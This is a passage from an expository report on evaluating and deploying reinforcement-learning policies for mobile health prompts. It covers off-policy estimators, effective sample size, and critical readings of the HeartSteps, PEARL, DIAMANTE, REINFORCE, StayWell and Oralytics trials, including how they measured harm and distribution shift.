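To make a **model-based estimate**, analysts fit a model instead of using weights. The model predicts the reward after each action and, for longer sequences, the next state. Analysts then calculate the reward the new policy would get if the model were right. This estimate is less noisy than a weighted one, but it will be wrong if the model is wrong, no matter how much data there is.

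A **doubly robust estimate** starts from the model and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors. For one decision it averages

q(s, π) + w · (R − q(s, a)),

where q(s, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action and q(s, π) is the prediction averaged over the new policy's actions. It is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct. In a micro-randomized trial the researchers set the probabilities themselves, so a poor model costs precision but should not bias the result.

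Rawat's simulation compares the three. Each cell gives the average error, then the typical size of the error in a single study.

| Method | Everything correct | Wrong model | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.06 (1.14) | Uses no model | 79.12 (86.68) |
| Model-based | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.41) | Uses no probabilities |
| Doubly robust | −0.03 (0.76) | −0.02 (0.78) | 0.08 (6.42) |

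When one input was wrong, the doubly robust estimate was still close to correct on average, but with wrong probabilities the estimate from a single study was typically off by 6.4 points. When both inputs were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was also biased by 1.7 points. The wrong model alone did surprisingly well because estimates that rely on weights are noisy with only 500 families. In a larger study, that noise would shrink, but the model's bias would remain.

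### Why long sequences defeat the weights

Prompts can affect later days, so evaluating a policy means following whole sequences of decisions. A sequence's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. If a trial sent prompts with probability 0.6, a policy that always sends matches 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of ten-decision sequences. Each of these gets a weight of (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, and the others get zero. For a policy that never sends, about 0.01 percent match, each with a weight of about 9,500.

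The analysis of HeartSteps V1, the first HeartSteps trial, included 37 people with 210 decision points each. Their data divide into 777 separate sequences of ten decisions, each covering two days. Even if everyone had always been available, on average fewer than five of these sequences would match a policy that always sends a prompt. The chance that a given participant got a prompt at all 210 decision points is less than one in 10⁴⁶.

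Analysts can measure the loss with the **effective sample size**, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted sequences that would give the same precision. For a policy that always sends, it equals the number of matching sequences, which is about five of the 777. For a policy that sends with probability 0.9, it is about 32. A policy close to the one used in the trial is much easier to evaluate.

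Two adjustments can reduce the error in these estimates. Analysts can leave out the weights of decisions made after a given reward, since those decisions cannot have affected it. They can also divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sequences, which adds a little bias but removes a lot of noise. With 64 decisions in Rawat's simulation, the typical error was 2.8 times the true value with neither adjustment, 2.1 times with the first and 0.29 times with both.

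A small sample can also miss the extreme weights. Rawat calculated that the variance of the weights was 256 for sequences of 16 decisions and about 5.8 billion for sequences of 64. But when Rawat estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated sequences, the estimate was lower for 64 decisions than for 32, even though the true variance is higher for 64, because the heaviest weights were too rare to appear in the simulation. A narrow confidence interval for a long sequence is therefore not enough by itself to show that an estimate is reliable.

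### Using long-run state frequencies

A policy's long-run average reward depends on how often users are in each state, what the policy does there and what reward follows. Analysts can therefore weight each moment in the trial data by a single ratio, which is how often its combination of state and action would occur under the new policy divided by how often it occurred in the trial.

Suppose a trial sent a prompt with probability 0.6 at each decision point, and users were tired of prompts at 40 percent of those points. After a prompt, a fresh user became tired with probability 0.35, and a tired user recovered with probability 0.15. A policy that always sends a prompt would then leave users tired 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 70 percent of the time. Each prompted decision point in the trial gets a weight of 0.7/(0.4 × 0.6) = 2.9 if the user was tired and 0.3/(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.83 if the user was fresh.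 These weights do not grow with the length of the trial.

In exchange, the method needs assumptions that importance sampling over whole histories does not:

- The recorded state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.
- People in the same state respond in the same way in week one and week six.
- The long-run average does not depend on the state in which a user starts.

Liao, Klasnja and Murphy (2019), in *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health*, warn that the second assumption is likely to fail if the state leaves out engagement or burden. They still preferred a long-run average reward to a discounted total, because habituation and burden make later rewards as important as early ones.

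Their method looks for an average reward η and a function Q that satisfy, as closely as possible,

η + Q(s, a) = average of [R + Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the new policy's action there. Q(s, a) measures how much better or worse than usual the future looks after action a in state s. The frequency ratio determines how wide the confidence interval is. In the example with tired users, if the noise is the same everywhere, their formula makes the variance 2.3 times what it would be with equal weights. The 210 decisions are then worth about 92.

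### Three policies for HeartSteps V1

The trial enrolled 44 healthy but sedentary adults for 42 days. At each of the five daily decision points, the software sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 if the participant was available. People who were driving or already walking did not count as available. Liao and colleagues wanted to use these data to plan a year-long study.

The analysis excluded three participants with technical problems and four who dropped out early. It also excluded decision points when participants were abroad, had technical problems or had no recorded outcome. The state included recent steps, location, temperature, time of day and the number of notifications in the past seven days. The reward was the logarithm of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point.

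The location-based policy sends a suggestion whenever the person is available and at home or work, where a more structured setting might make it easier to respond. About 44 percent of available decision points met this condition. The table compares this policy with always sending to available people and with never sending.

| Policy | Estimated average reward | Location-based policy minus this one | 95% interval for the difference |
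|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 3.155 | – | – |
| Always send | 3.127 | 0.028 | −0.161 to 0.217 |
| Never send | 2.962 | 0.193 | −0.016 to 0.402 |

Both intervals include zero. Converted from logarithms, they range from 2 percent fewer to 49 percent more steps with the location-based policy than with never sending, and from 15 percent fewer to 24 percent more than with always sending. Liao and colleagues translate the estimated gain over never sending into about 55 steps per half hour. That figure is rough because a difference in average logarithms does not convert exactly into a difference in average steps.

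The trial does not establish that the location-based policy gets people walking more than sending no suggestions does, or that it works better or worse than always sending. It also does not establish that the policies are equivalent. Nor do the results show that any of them is safe, because the reward does not account for annoyance and the analysis excludes the people who left early. The location-based policy would send fewer than half as many suggestions as always sending, which is a sensible reason to prefer it if prompts are a burden, but that reason is separate from these estimates.

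The intervals may also be slightly too narrow. When Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 25 or 40 people, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 92 to 95 percent of the time. Those simulations satisfied the method's assumptions. In the real trial, the effect of suggestions faded within weeks, so estimates for a whole year probably overstate the benefit of sending them.

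The researchers specified these three policies in advance. An algorithm that instead searches the data for the best policy will tend to pick one whose estimated reward is too high by chance. Suppose ten policies are all as good as never sending, and each estimate has an independent error as large as the one for the location-based policy. The one with the highest estimate would appear to raise the reward by about 0.16, nearly the 0.193 in the table. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (Wei, 2025) explains that standard confidence intervals can fail when several policies are tied for best, and develops alternatives. A simpler safeguard is to evaluate the chosen policy on participants whose data were not used to choose it.

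### Rarely tried actions and unavailable users

If the trial never took an action in some state, weighting the data cannot recover the action's effect there, and any model-based estimate is only a guess. Probability clipping prevents this for single decisions, but rare actions still get large weights. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) warns that small trials with probabilities such as 0.1 or 0.9 can give unstable estimates and confidence intervals that contain the true value less often than they should.

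A trial can also test each action often at individual decisions but rarely reach the states a new policy would produce. HeartSteps V1 gave every available participant a 0.6 chance of a suggestion, but its state included the number of notifications in the past seven days. Someone who was always available would average 21 suggestions a week and get 30 or more in only about one week in 1,000. For that person, a policy that always sends would bring the count to 35 every week, while one that never sends would keep it at zero, a count participants would rarely have had after the first few days. The estimates for both policies therefore rely heavily on extrapolation.

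Moments when people are unavailable need separate treatment because no policy sends prompts then. Suppose people are unavailable at 20 percent of decision points, mostly because they are already walking, and take 800 steps in the next half hour. As before, available people average 300 steps with a prompt and 250 without. If analysts mistake the unavailable moments for ordinary decisions not to send, the average without a prompt rises to 462 steps, and a helpful prompt appears harmful. The trial also provides no data on prompting people it treated as unavailable. If a new version of the app uses a looser definition of "available", analysts cannot use the old data to estimate the effect on the additional people it prompts.

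### Outcomes that go missing

A prompt can affect whether the software records an outcome at all. Suppose half of users take 400 steps after a prompt. The other half are irritated and take 100, and 60 percent of them also remove the wristband, so their steps go unrecorded. The true average is 250 steps, but the recorded average is about 314. If users average 270 steps without a prompt, the prompt lowers activity by 20 steps but appears to raise it by about 44.

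*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard estimates remain unbiased if the recorded data fully explain who goes missing, but can be biased if missingness depends on the unseen outcome. The data alone cannot show which condition holds. To handle dropout, the paper proposes giving more weight to people who stayed despite a high estimated chance of leaving.

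*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses later data to estimate missing survey scores. If Ruth skips a survey but her step count is available the next day, analysts can estimate the missing score from her steps, using the relationship between scores and later steps in answered surveys. This requires later steps to carry information about the score. It also requires that skipping the survey be unrelated to later steps after accounting for the score and for Ruth's state and prompts. The method can also evaluate a policy that reacts to missing answers, for example by sending fewer prompts after a skipped survey. It cannot estimate the missing score if Ruth takes off the wristband, because the later data are then missing too.

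Both corrections estimate what the reward would have been if no data were missing. That is useful for measuring activity, but a user leaving because of the prompts is one of the harms a reviewer is looking for. Reports should therefore count dropout as a separate outcome.

### Hidden causes

In data from ordinary use, an unrecorded factor may influence both whether a prompt is sent and the outcome. If coaches send extra messages to people who sound low on the phone, those messages will seem to reduce activity. Doubly robust estimates do not solve this, because the outcome model and the estimated prompt probabilities both omit that factor.

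Randomization removes this problem for the choice of prompt, but unrecorded burden can still distort estimates based on how often each recorded state occurs. Suppose two users have the same recorded state but only one is fed up. A policy that always sends prompts would produce more fed-up users than the trial did, so an estimate based on the trial's mix of fed-up and other users would overstate the policy's benefit.

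### When the policy also decides what to measure

Changing a query policy changes which answers are collected, as well as the user's experience. According to *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), old data can support an evaluation of a new policy if measuring has no direct effect on the person, or if past decisions to measure depended only on recorded information. If neither condition holds, the policy's value cannot in general be worked out from the data.

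Surveys can be a burden, as Gao and colleagues assume, so designers should not count on the first condition. They can meet the second by randomizing queries and recording the probability of each one, as they do for prompts.

The old trial must also have included surveys at the times the new policy would use. If it surveyed people only on Sundays, the probability of a Wednesday survey was zero, so reweighting can't evaluate a policy that surveys on Wednesdays. Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, proves that even unlimited data may not be enough. In one example, a study records each person's state at the first of four times and their average over all four. Two populations can produce identical data in this study, even though measuring at the second and third times instead would explain 68 percent of the variation in the average in one population and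 83 percent in the other. A few well-chosen extra measurements can settle the question, so it is worth adding some randomly timed surveys to a trial in advance.

### What a report should disclose

Several of these items come from *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. It also warns that agreement between estimators is only a diagnostic, because the estimators can share the same wrong assumptions.

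- The source of the prompt and query probabilities, and the definition of "available"
- Results from at least two kinds of estimator, including any disagreement
- Confidence intervals for the differences from never sending and from the current policy
- The effective sample size, the largest weights and the share of decisions with little or no support in the data
- The number of people and moments excluded, and the rates of missing outcomes with and without a prompt
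- The number of policies tried, and whether the final evaluation used separate participants
- The length of the trial compared with the intended period of use

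## Testing the policy in a randomized trial

Estimates from an earlier trial's data can narrow the choice of policies, but they depend on assumptions about situations that trial rarely reached. A new randomized trial needs fewer assumptions, because researchers assign the learned policy at random and follow every group for the same period. The trial can show only how the policy performs relative to what the other groups receive.

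### Which comparison answers which question

Suppose people walk 5,000 steps a day without prompts, 5,200 with prompts at random times, 5,250 with prompts timed by a fixed rule and 5,260 with prompts timed by a learned policy. The learned policy adds 260 steps compared with sending no prompts, but 200 of those come from sending prompts at all. It adds 60 steps over random timing and only 10 over the fixed rule.

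| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random prompts and no prompts | Do prompts help even when nobody chooses the moment? |
| Learned policy and no prompts | Does the whole package help? |
| Fixed rule and random prompts | Do the experts choose better than chance? |
| Learned policy and random prompts | Does learning what to send, or when, help? |
| Learned policy and fixed rule | Is the learning software worth the extra trouble? |

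The comparison with random prompts is fair only if both groups get about the same number. Otherwise a learned policy could do better just by sending more.

A policy can beat random prompts in a fair comparison without having learned about individuals. It may only have found a time of day that suits nearly everyone, as the best algorithm in the ADAPT simulations seems to have done. To test whether the policy learned about individuals, researchers could add a group that gets its overall mix of messages and times, shuffled between users. None of the trials below had such a group.

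### PEARL's four groups

PEARL made all five comparisons. Lee and colleagues recruited Fitbit users in the United States, aged 22 to 60, who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They randomized 3,304 people to no nudges, 3,337 to nudges with a random theme and time, 3,419 to a fixed rule and 3,403 to the learned policy. The fixed rule used a survey from the start of the study, so someone who reported trouble with planning, for example, got more nudges about planning. All four groups kept Fitbit's ordinary notifications, including reminders to be active, so even the control group got some prompts.

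The table shows differences in how much daily steps changed from the month before the study. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | 95% interval, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random minus control | 78 | 63 | −102 to 228 |
| Fixed minus random | −20 | 12 | −148 to 172 |
| Learned minus random | 218 | 147 | −15 to 309 |
| Learned minus fixed | 238 | 135 | −25 to 295 |
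| Learned minus control | 296 | 210 | 46 to 374 |

The team had planned to judge the trial on the first four comparisons in month 2, and none was statistically significant. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-value for the learned policy against random nudges was about 0.2. The learned policy's lead over control was significant (p = 0.01). The abstract presents this result as a planned comparison, but it was not one of the four. The best record of the plan is the protocol, *Evaluating PEARL*, which Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues (2024) posted on a public registry. The team registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov only retrospectively.

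Month 1 provides fairly good evidence that learning helped, since the lead of 218 steps over random nudges had a p-value of 0.005. The month 2 result is inconclusive because a trial with this precision would detect a true lead of 147 steps only about 43 percent of the time. It is weak evidence both against a benefit and that the benefit faded. In a model of the whole study, the learned policy's lead over control shrank by 0.6 steps a day, with an interval from shrinking by 3.4 to growing by 2.2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect weakened because the reward did not account for whether users would stay engaged. This is plausible, but there needs to be better evidence that the effect weakened at all.

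A trial needs a control group because step counts can rise for reasons other than the policy. In month 1, people on the learned policy walked 676 more steps a day than before the study, but people in the control group also walked 390 more. The study enrolled people between February and June, so better weather may explain part of the control group's increase.

The p-values for the learned group are probably somewhat too small because the standard analysis treats participants as independent. The policy learned from everyone in the group, so one person's response could change the nudges that others got. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

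### What PEARL's policy seems to have learned

Compared with random selection, the learned policy sent 10 percent more nudges about ability and 7 percent more in the afternoon slot. Fixed characteristics influenced it most, specifically walking patterns before the study, weight and age. Among the inputs that changed during the study, the previous day's step count had the most influence. Much of the gain may therefore have come from preferences that many users shared, which a simple rule could now follow.

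The fixed rule was also a weak baseline because it sent many nudges about "physical opportunity", the theme users liked least, with 79 percent positive ratings compared with 90 percent for ability. Comments suggested that these nudges often relied on sidewalks or stairs that people didn't have nearby. A rule that avoided this theme might have done better.

### The people missing from PEARL's analysis

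The step results cover 7,711 of the 13,463 people randomized, which is 57 percent, not the 68 percent given in the final paper. The earlier preprint, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), contains the same error and also gives two conflicting baselines, about 7,200 and 5,618 steps a day. The final paper uses 5,618 throughout.

Of the people left out, 1,522 had withdrawn and 1,511 had too little step data, meaning fewer than seven days with at least 500 steps in the month before the study or in at least one study month. If these two groups do not overlap, another 2,719 people were left out, probably mostly because their Fitbit data showed that they already walked at least 8,000 steps a day.

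These exclusions limit what PEARL can show about burden. The step analysis would exclude someone who got fed up in week two and permanently stopped wearing the Fitbit, so the result describes only people who kept wearing the device. The analysis kept 54.9 percent of the control group, 57.0 percent of the random group and 58.6 percent of each of the other two. The control group's lower share is consistent with its higher withdrawal rate and again suggests that nudges did not lead people to drop out.

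However, the control group is a poor baseline for measuring burden. According to the preprint, the consent process told people that their group would affect the messages they received, so people who got none could guess that they were in the control group. If some of them left out of disappointment, that could hide any departures that nudges caused in the other groups. Comparing the three nudge groups can't show the effect of more nudges either, because all three got one a day. A trial would need to vary the number of nudges and report how many of all the people randomized were still using the app at the end.

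The exit surveys have the same gap. Only 2,059 people repeated the questionnaire about their capability, opportunity and motivation to be active, which is 26.7 percent of those analysed and 15 percent of everyone randomized. The group counts for a separate feedback survey add up to 2,151 respondents, but the final paper gives a total of 2,985.

Among those who answered the feedback survey, 37 percent of the learned group rated the nudges' customization favourably, compared with 27 percent of the random group. This suggests that some users noticed a difference. But 11 percent of control respondents, who had never received the nudges, also rated the customization favourably, and 49 percent would recommend the nudges. Goodwill towards the study evidently affected the answers, and the people most annoyed by the nudges had probably already dropped out.

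### DIAMANTE's large gain

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports the DIAMANTE trial, which tested daily text messages on people with both diabetes and symptoms of depression. The team randomly assigned participants to one of three groups for 24 weeks. One group received a weekly question about mood, the second received that question plus random daily messages, and the third received the question plus messages chosen by a learning algorithm. The team planned to recruit 276 people but recruited 195, partly because of the pandemic. It then excluded 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, nine with too little step data and five with implausible step counts, leaving 168.

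| Group | People analysed | Estimated daily steps, day 1 | Estimated daily steps, day 168 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly mood question only | 57 | 3,480 | 3,616 | 136 |
| Random messages | 56 | 3,698 | 3,757 | 59 |
| Learned messages | 55 | 3,197 | 3,803 | 606 |

Daily steps rose much faster in the learned group than in either other group (p ≤ 0.001 for both comparisons). Aguilera and colleagues conclude that personalization by reinforcement learning works, but three features of the trial make the result less convincing.

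The learned group started lowest and finished only 46 steps ahead of the random group. The starting differences were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. If the learned group began in an unusually inactive period, its steps would have risen anyway. The learned group averaged about 230 fewer steps a day than the random group over the 24 weeks, according to the model's estimates.

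The learned group also got about 18 percent more messages than the random group. Each day the software chose a feedback message and a motivational message, and "no message" was an option for both. The random group got no feedback message 19.5 percent of the time and no motivational message 24.3 percent of the time. For the learned group, the figures were 6.0 and 9.3 percent. A rule that always sent both messages might have worked equally well.

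Finally, the statistical model let each person start at a different level but assumed that everyone in a group changed at the same rate. People's activity drifts up and down for many reasons over six months, so this assumption probably makes the p-values too small.

The benefit also varied with how people joined. Among the 63 people recruited in San Francisco's public clinics, the learned group's daily step count rose by 6.0 steps with each day of the trial, significantly more than in the other groups. Among the 105 recruited online, it rose by 2.3 steps with each day, which was not significantly different from the other groups.

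### REINFORCE and StayWell

REINFORCE is the clearest example of a trial that cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of messaging. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For six months, 29 of them got a daily text chosen by an algorithm, while the other 31 got only an introductory text and occasional reminders to connect their bottles.

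Average adherence was 74.3 percent with the texts and 67.7 percent without, a difference of 6.6 points. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start raised the estimate to 13.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 to 27.1. Such a large change is a reason for caution in a trial this small. Only one person in the text group and three in the control group did not complete follow-up, and the analysis included all 60 participants.

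Lauffenburger and colleagues say they cannot assess the benefit of personalization because no group got generic texts. As evidence that the algorithm learned, they report that the types of message sent explained more than 40 percent of the variation in daily adherence by the end of the trial, up from much less at first. But the algorithm chose messages partly based on patients' characteristics, so message types could predict which patients take their pills without influencing adherence.

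A much larger trial that did include a group with random messages found no clear benefit. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) tested StayWell, a 60-day programme that texts people tips based on psychotherapy. Everyone received a daily request to rate their mood. One group also got tips chosen by an algorithm, another got random tips, and a control group got no tips. The analysis covered 1,121 adults, of whom 949 completed the final questionnaires.

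| Group | Change in depression score | Change in anxiety score | Mood requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tips | −3.14 | −2.94 | 74% |
| Random tips | −2.50 | −2.10 | 76% |
| Mood requests only | −2.66 | −2.18 | 81% |

All groups improved, and the differences between them were not statistically significant for depression (p = 0.23) or anxiety (p = 0.053). In an exploratory analysis, people whose depression was mild or minimal at the start did better with learned tips than with random ones. This could easily be due to chance, since the team divided the sample in several ways after seeing the main findings.

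Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood may itself help, or that the algorithm did not personalize enough. Their counts of tips strongly support the second explanation. With seven options, including no tip, chance alone would give each person about eight days of each option. The averages in the learned group ranged from 7.98 to 8.44, and nobody in that group got the same option more than 18 times, which was also the maximum in the random group. If the algorithm had found an option that suited a user and kept sending it, that user should have received it many more times. The learned policy's choices were close to random, so the trial provides little evidence about what successful learning could do. Each user's algorithm learned only from that user's mood ratings, and 60 days of ratings were probably too few.

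A programming error also affected 97 people in the learned group, and the team removed them. Removing people from only one group can make the groups less comparable, even when the reason is technical.

Two further trials may add evidence, though only one may be able to isolate the effect of learning. Trella and colleagues planned a second, randomized controlled phase of Oralytics for spring 2025, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026. ADAPT will randomize 150 patients to receive the ADAPT programme or not, and separately to receive a component aimed at intrinsic motivation or not. Liu and colleagues describe a first phase of random suggestions, but no group continues to receive them afterwards. The trial can therefore test the programme as a whole, but a good result would not show that learning was responsible.

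### Testing whether the algorithm learned

Researchers can also examine the algorithm's own estimates. Suppose its estimate of how much a prompt helps Nadia stays above zero for two months. Those 60 nightly estimates are much weaker evidence than 60 independent ones, because each uses almost the same data as the one before. If she happened to walk after a few prompts in the first week, the estimate could stay positive for a long time, even if prompts do nothing for her.

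A resampling analysis tests this by rerunning the trial in a simulation where there is nothing to learn. Trella and colleagues used one to check what the Oralytics algorithm had learned from the 72 participants with usable data.

1. They chose a situation. One was a morning when the participant had recently averaged about 28 seconds of brushing, had received prompts at 45 percent of recent brushing times and had not opened the app the day before.
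2. For every weekly update in the real trial, they took the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit in that situation and divided it by the estimate's uncertainty. For Nadia's lunchtime prompt, this would be 0.10/0.20 = 0.5.
3. They fitted a model of brushing to each participant's data, then set the benefit of a prompt in the chosen situation to zero.
4. They ran the whole trial 500 times with these simulated participants, who joined on the real dates. Each time, the algorithm made new random draws and learned from the results.
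5. They compared the real sequence of estimates with the 500 simulated ones. If the real sequence moved well away from the others, chance was an unlikely explanation.

The team did this for 16 situations, covering every combination of two values each for time of day, app use, brushing and recent prompts. They highlight three results.

| Time | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened app the day before | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Could chance explain it? |
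|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A prompt helps | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt does not help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Yes |

In the third situation, the real and simulated estimates looked almost the same, and both rose over the trial. A reader who saw only the graph of the real estimates would probably have concluded that the algorithm had learned something.

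The other two results are good evidence that the algorithm learned, but testing 16 situations at a 5 percent error rate would likely produce about one false finding. The second result may also partly reflect the designers' beliefs, because the reward penalizes frequent prompts to good brushers and the algorithm's linear model can extend that penalty to similar situations.

The algorithm also pooled everyone's data, so it learned about kinds of moments rather than particular people. Trella and colleagues compared pooled learning with separate learning for each person in a simulator built from the trial. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without, so separate learning would have gained nothing in 70 days.

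### Personalization that chance can imitate

The resampling method comes from HeartSteps, where the algorithm learned separately for each user. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) define personalization as learning which action works better in a given state and then choosing it more often. They looked for users whose estimates pointed the same way at least 90 percent of the time and found 18 among the 63 with enough data.

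They then reran the trial 500 times, setting the benefit of suggestions to zero for everyone. About 20 percent of these reruns had at least 18 such users, so the total is not evidence of personalization.

The direction of the estimates is more informative. In the real trial, suggestions seemed to help 17 of the 18 users, more than in any rerun. Suggestions more often appeared unhelpful in the reruns, probably because the algorithm subtracts an amount for later burden, which leaves a negative result when the true benefit is zero. The algorithm had therefore probably learned that suggestions helped many people. Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 users with that user's own reruns and found that chance was an unlikely explanation for the results of 13.

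They also tested whether the algorithm had learned to treat situations differently.

| Feature | Users with a consistent pattern | Compared with 500 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| How variable the user's steps had been at that time of day | 39 of 60 | More than in any rerun |
| Whether the user was at home or work | 7 of 12 | More than in any rerun |
| How much the user had engaged with the app | 4 of 43 | Fewer than in the reruns |

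The designers had expected all three features to matter, so this kind of result can help them decide what to keep in the next version. But the reruns depend on a model of users that has the same form as the algorithm's own, and a different model could change the result.

A positive result from a resampling analysis shows that an algorithm's estimates contain real information about users. In Oralytics and HeartSteps, it could not show whether users were better off, because everyone got the learned policy. To show both, a trial needs a resampling analysis and a group that gets random prompts. PEARL had such a group but reported no resampling analysis.

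### Measuring harm

A trial that measures only steps or symptoms can miss most of the harms described at the start. For each group, researchers should record at least opt-outs, muted notifications, complaints, non-response, adverse events and results by subgroup. The four trials with comparison groups recorded these unevenly.

| Measure | PEARL | DIAMANTE | REINFORCE | StayWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
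| Opt-outs | 1,522 withdrew | People could text STOP, but no count | 4 did not complete follow-up | 54 texted STOP |
| Muted notifications | No count | No count | No count | No count |
| Complaints | Ratings and comments on nudges | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Non-response | People with too little step data | Missing days in each group | Unused pill bottles in each group | Unanswered mood requests in each group |
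| Adverse events | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 20 safety alerts |
| Benefit by subgroup | Mainly enrolment month | Recruitment source | Several patient characteristics | Severity of symptoms |

The lack of data on muting is a serious problem. PEARL's participants could switch notifications off in the app and stay in the study, and they would still count as having received every nudge. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that they know when DIAMANTE sent its messages but not whether anyone read them. A phone app can usually check its notification setting once a day, so muting would be easy to record.

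StayWell has the best record of harm, including some randomized evidence of burden. People in the two groups that got tips answered a smaller share of mood requests than people who got only the requests. The difference was 5 to 7 percentage points and was significant for both groups. The extra messages probably made people less willing to reply. But every analysis excludes the 54 people who texted STOP, after an average of 17 days, and the paper does not report which groups they were in. If most of them had been getting tips, the true burden would be larger.

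The trial's safety alerts depended on keywords such as "kill" and "die". Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false alarms, set off by words like "skills" and "San Diego". In the remaining case, a participant had written about wanting to die. The lead researcher texted to check that the person was safe, and the team sent details of crisis services. Such events can therefore occur even in trials of ordinary wellbeing messages. More than one participant may have been in distress, because keywords cannot detect people who describe their distress in other words or stop replying.

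Small trials can't rule out rare harms, even if they record every adverse event. If none of the 29 people who got REINFORCE's texts had suffered a serious harm, the true rate could still have been almost 10 percent. The upper limit would be about 5 percent for the 55 people who got DIAMANTE's learned messages and about 0.1 percent for the 3,403 people in PEARL's learned group. Only PEARL was large enough to provide useful evidence about uncommon harms, but its paper reports no adverse events data.

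Subgroup results also need to cover harm. The four trials compared benefits across subgroups, but none reported which subgroups opted out more or got worse. Unlike a simulator, a trial cannot show what would have happened to the same person without prompts, but it can compare the share of people in each trial arm who ended up much worse than they began, for example with 1,000 fewer daily steps or a clearly higher depression score. If that share is larger under the learned policy than with no prompts, the policy is probably harming some people, even when the average improves.

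## Moving the policy from a trial into ordinary use

A trial tests a policy on certain people, using certain devices, with staff on hand, and all of these can change after release. Some of these distribution shifts are harmless. If new users spend more time at home than the trial's participants did, but a prompt at home has the same effect on them, the policy's estimates are still right. Problems start when a signal no longer means what it did in the trial, or when prompts have a different effect in the same recorded situation.

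### How ordinary use differs from a trial

| What changes | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Night-shift workers join an app that researchers tested on office workers | Prompts arrive while people sleep |
| Payment and staff contact | Nobody pays users to answer surveys or helps them reconnect a wristband | The software loses the data behind its beliefs |
| Devices | A new wristband misses slow steps | Active users look sedentary and get extra prompts |
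| Seasons and routines | A policy that learned in spring runs in winter | It suggests walks on icy evenings |
| Length of use | A policy from a 12-week trial runs for a year | Users tire in ways the trial was too short to record |
| The policy's own behaviour | The trial sent prompts half the time, but the learned policy sends them 90 percent of the time | Users grow more tired of prompts than the trial's participants did |

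Losing payment and staff contact probably matters most for policies that depend on surveys. If Ruth answers 80 percent of her weekly surveys, the software gets about 29 answers in 36 weeks. If she answers 18 percent, the adherence reported for the Grow It! app, the software gets about six, and the policy learns mostly from scores the software predicted.

The last kind of shift can happen even if the users and devices stay the same. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that a prompt may have different effects under different schedules. A policy therefore has to be accurate in the situations it creates, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out.

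### A measured shift between HeartSteps trials

The best measurements come from *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compares two HeartSteps trials in Seattle with a later one in Southern California. The later trial enrolled overweight, sedentary adults and began after the pandemic started.

| Hourly step data | Seattle, 113 people | Southern California, 72 people |
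|---|---|---|
| Mean | 329 | 350 |
| Median | 21 | 129 |
| Hours with no steps | 42.2% | 11.5% |
| Busiest times | Noon to 3 p.m. | 6 to 9 a.m. and 3 to 6 p.m. |

Tracking only average steps would have shown a 6 percent rise and missed most of the change. A rule that sends a prompt after an hour without steps would apply to 42 percent of hours in Seattle but 11.5 percent in California.

Part of the difference probably comes from how steps were recorded rather than how active people were. The California records average about 8,630 hours per person, nearly every hour of a 12-month trial. People sleep for about a third of those hours, so far more than 11.5 percent should contain no steps. Xu and colleagues suggest that participants wore the tracker mainly when active, and the software may also have handled gaps differently. Either way, the difference would affect the policy, because the policy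 acts on the recorded step counts.

The change also made some simulators unrealistic. When the populations were similar, a method that resamples earlier data had produced the most realistic days of any method without access to the target data. After the move to California, it produced the least realistic days. The team's own simulator did much better, partly because the team adjusted it using a forecast of when the new participants would walk. A language model, rather than an expert, made that forecast, which missed the pronounced morning peak. The paper also says the model correctly predicted that the Californians would be less active, but their average step count was slightly higher.

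These results describe walking patterns and don't measure how well a policy performs. Some methods use old data to choose or initialize an algorithm. Gazi and colleagues conclude that researchers have little systematic understanding of how well these methods work after such a shift.

### Finding effects that carry over

People in two cities can walk different amounts and still respond to prompts in the same way. In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) call a set of state variables effect-invariant if an action has the same effect everywhere on people with the same values of those variables.

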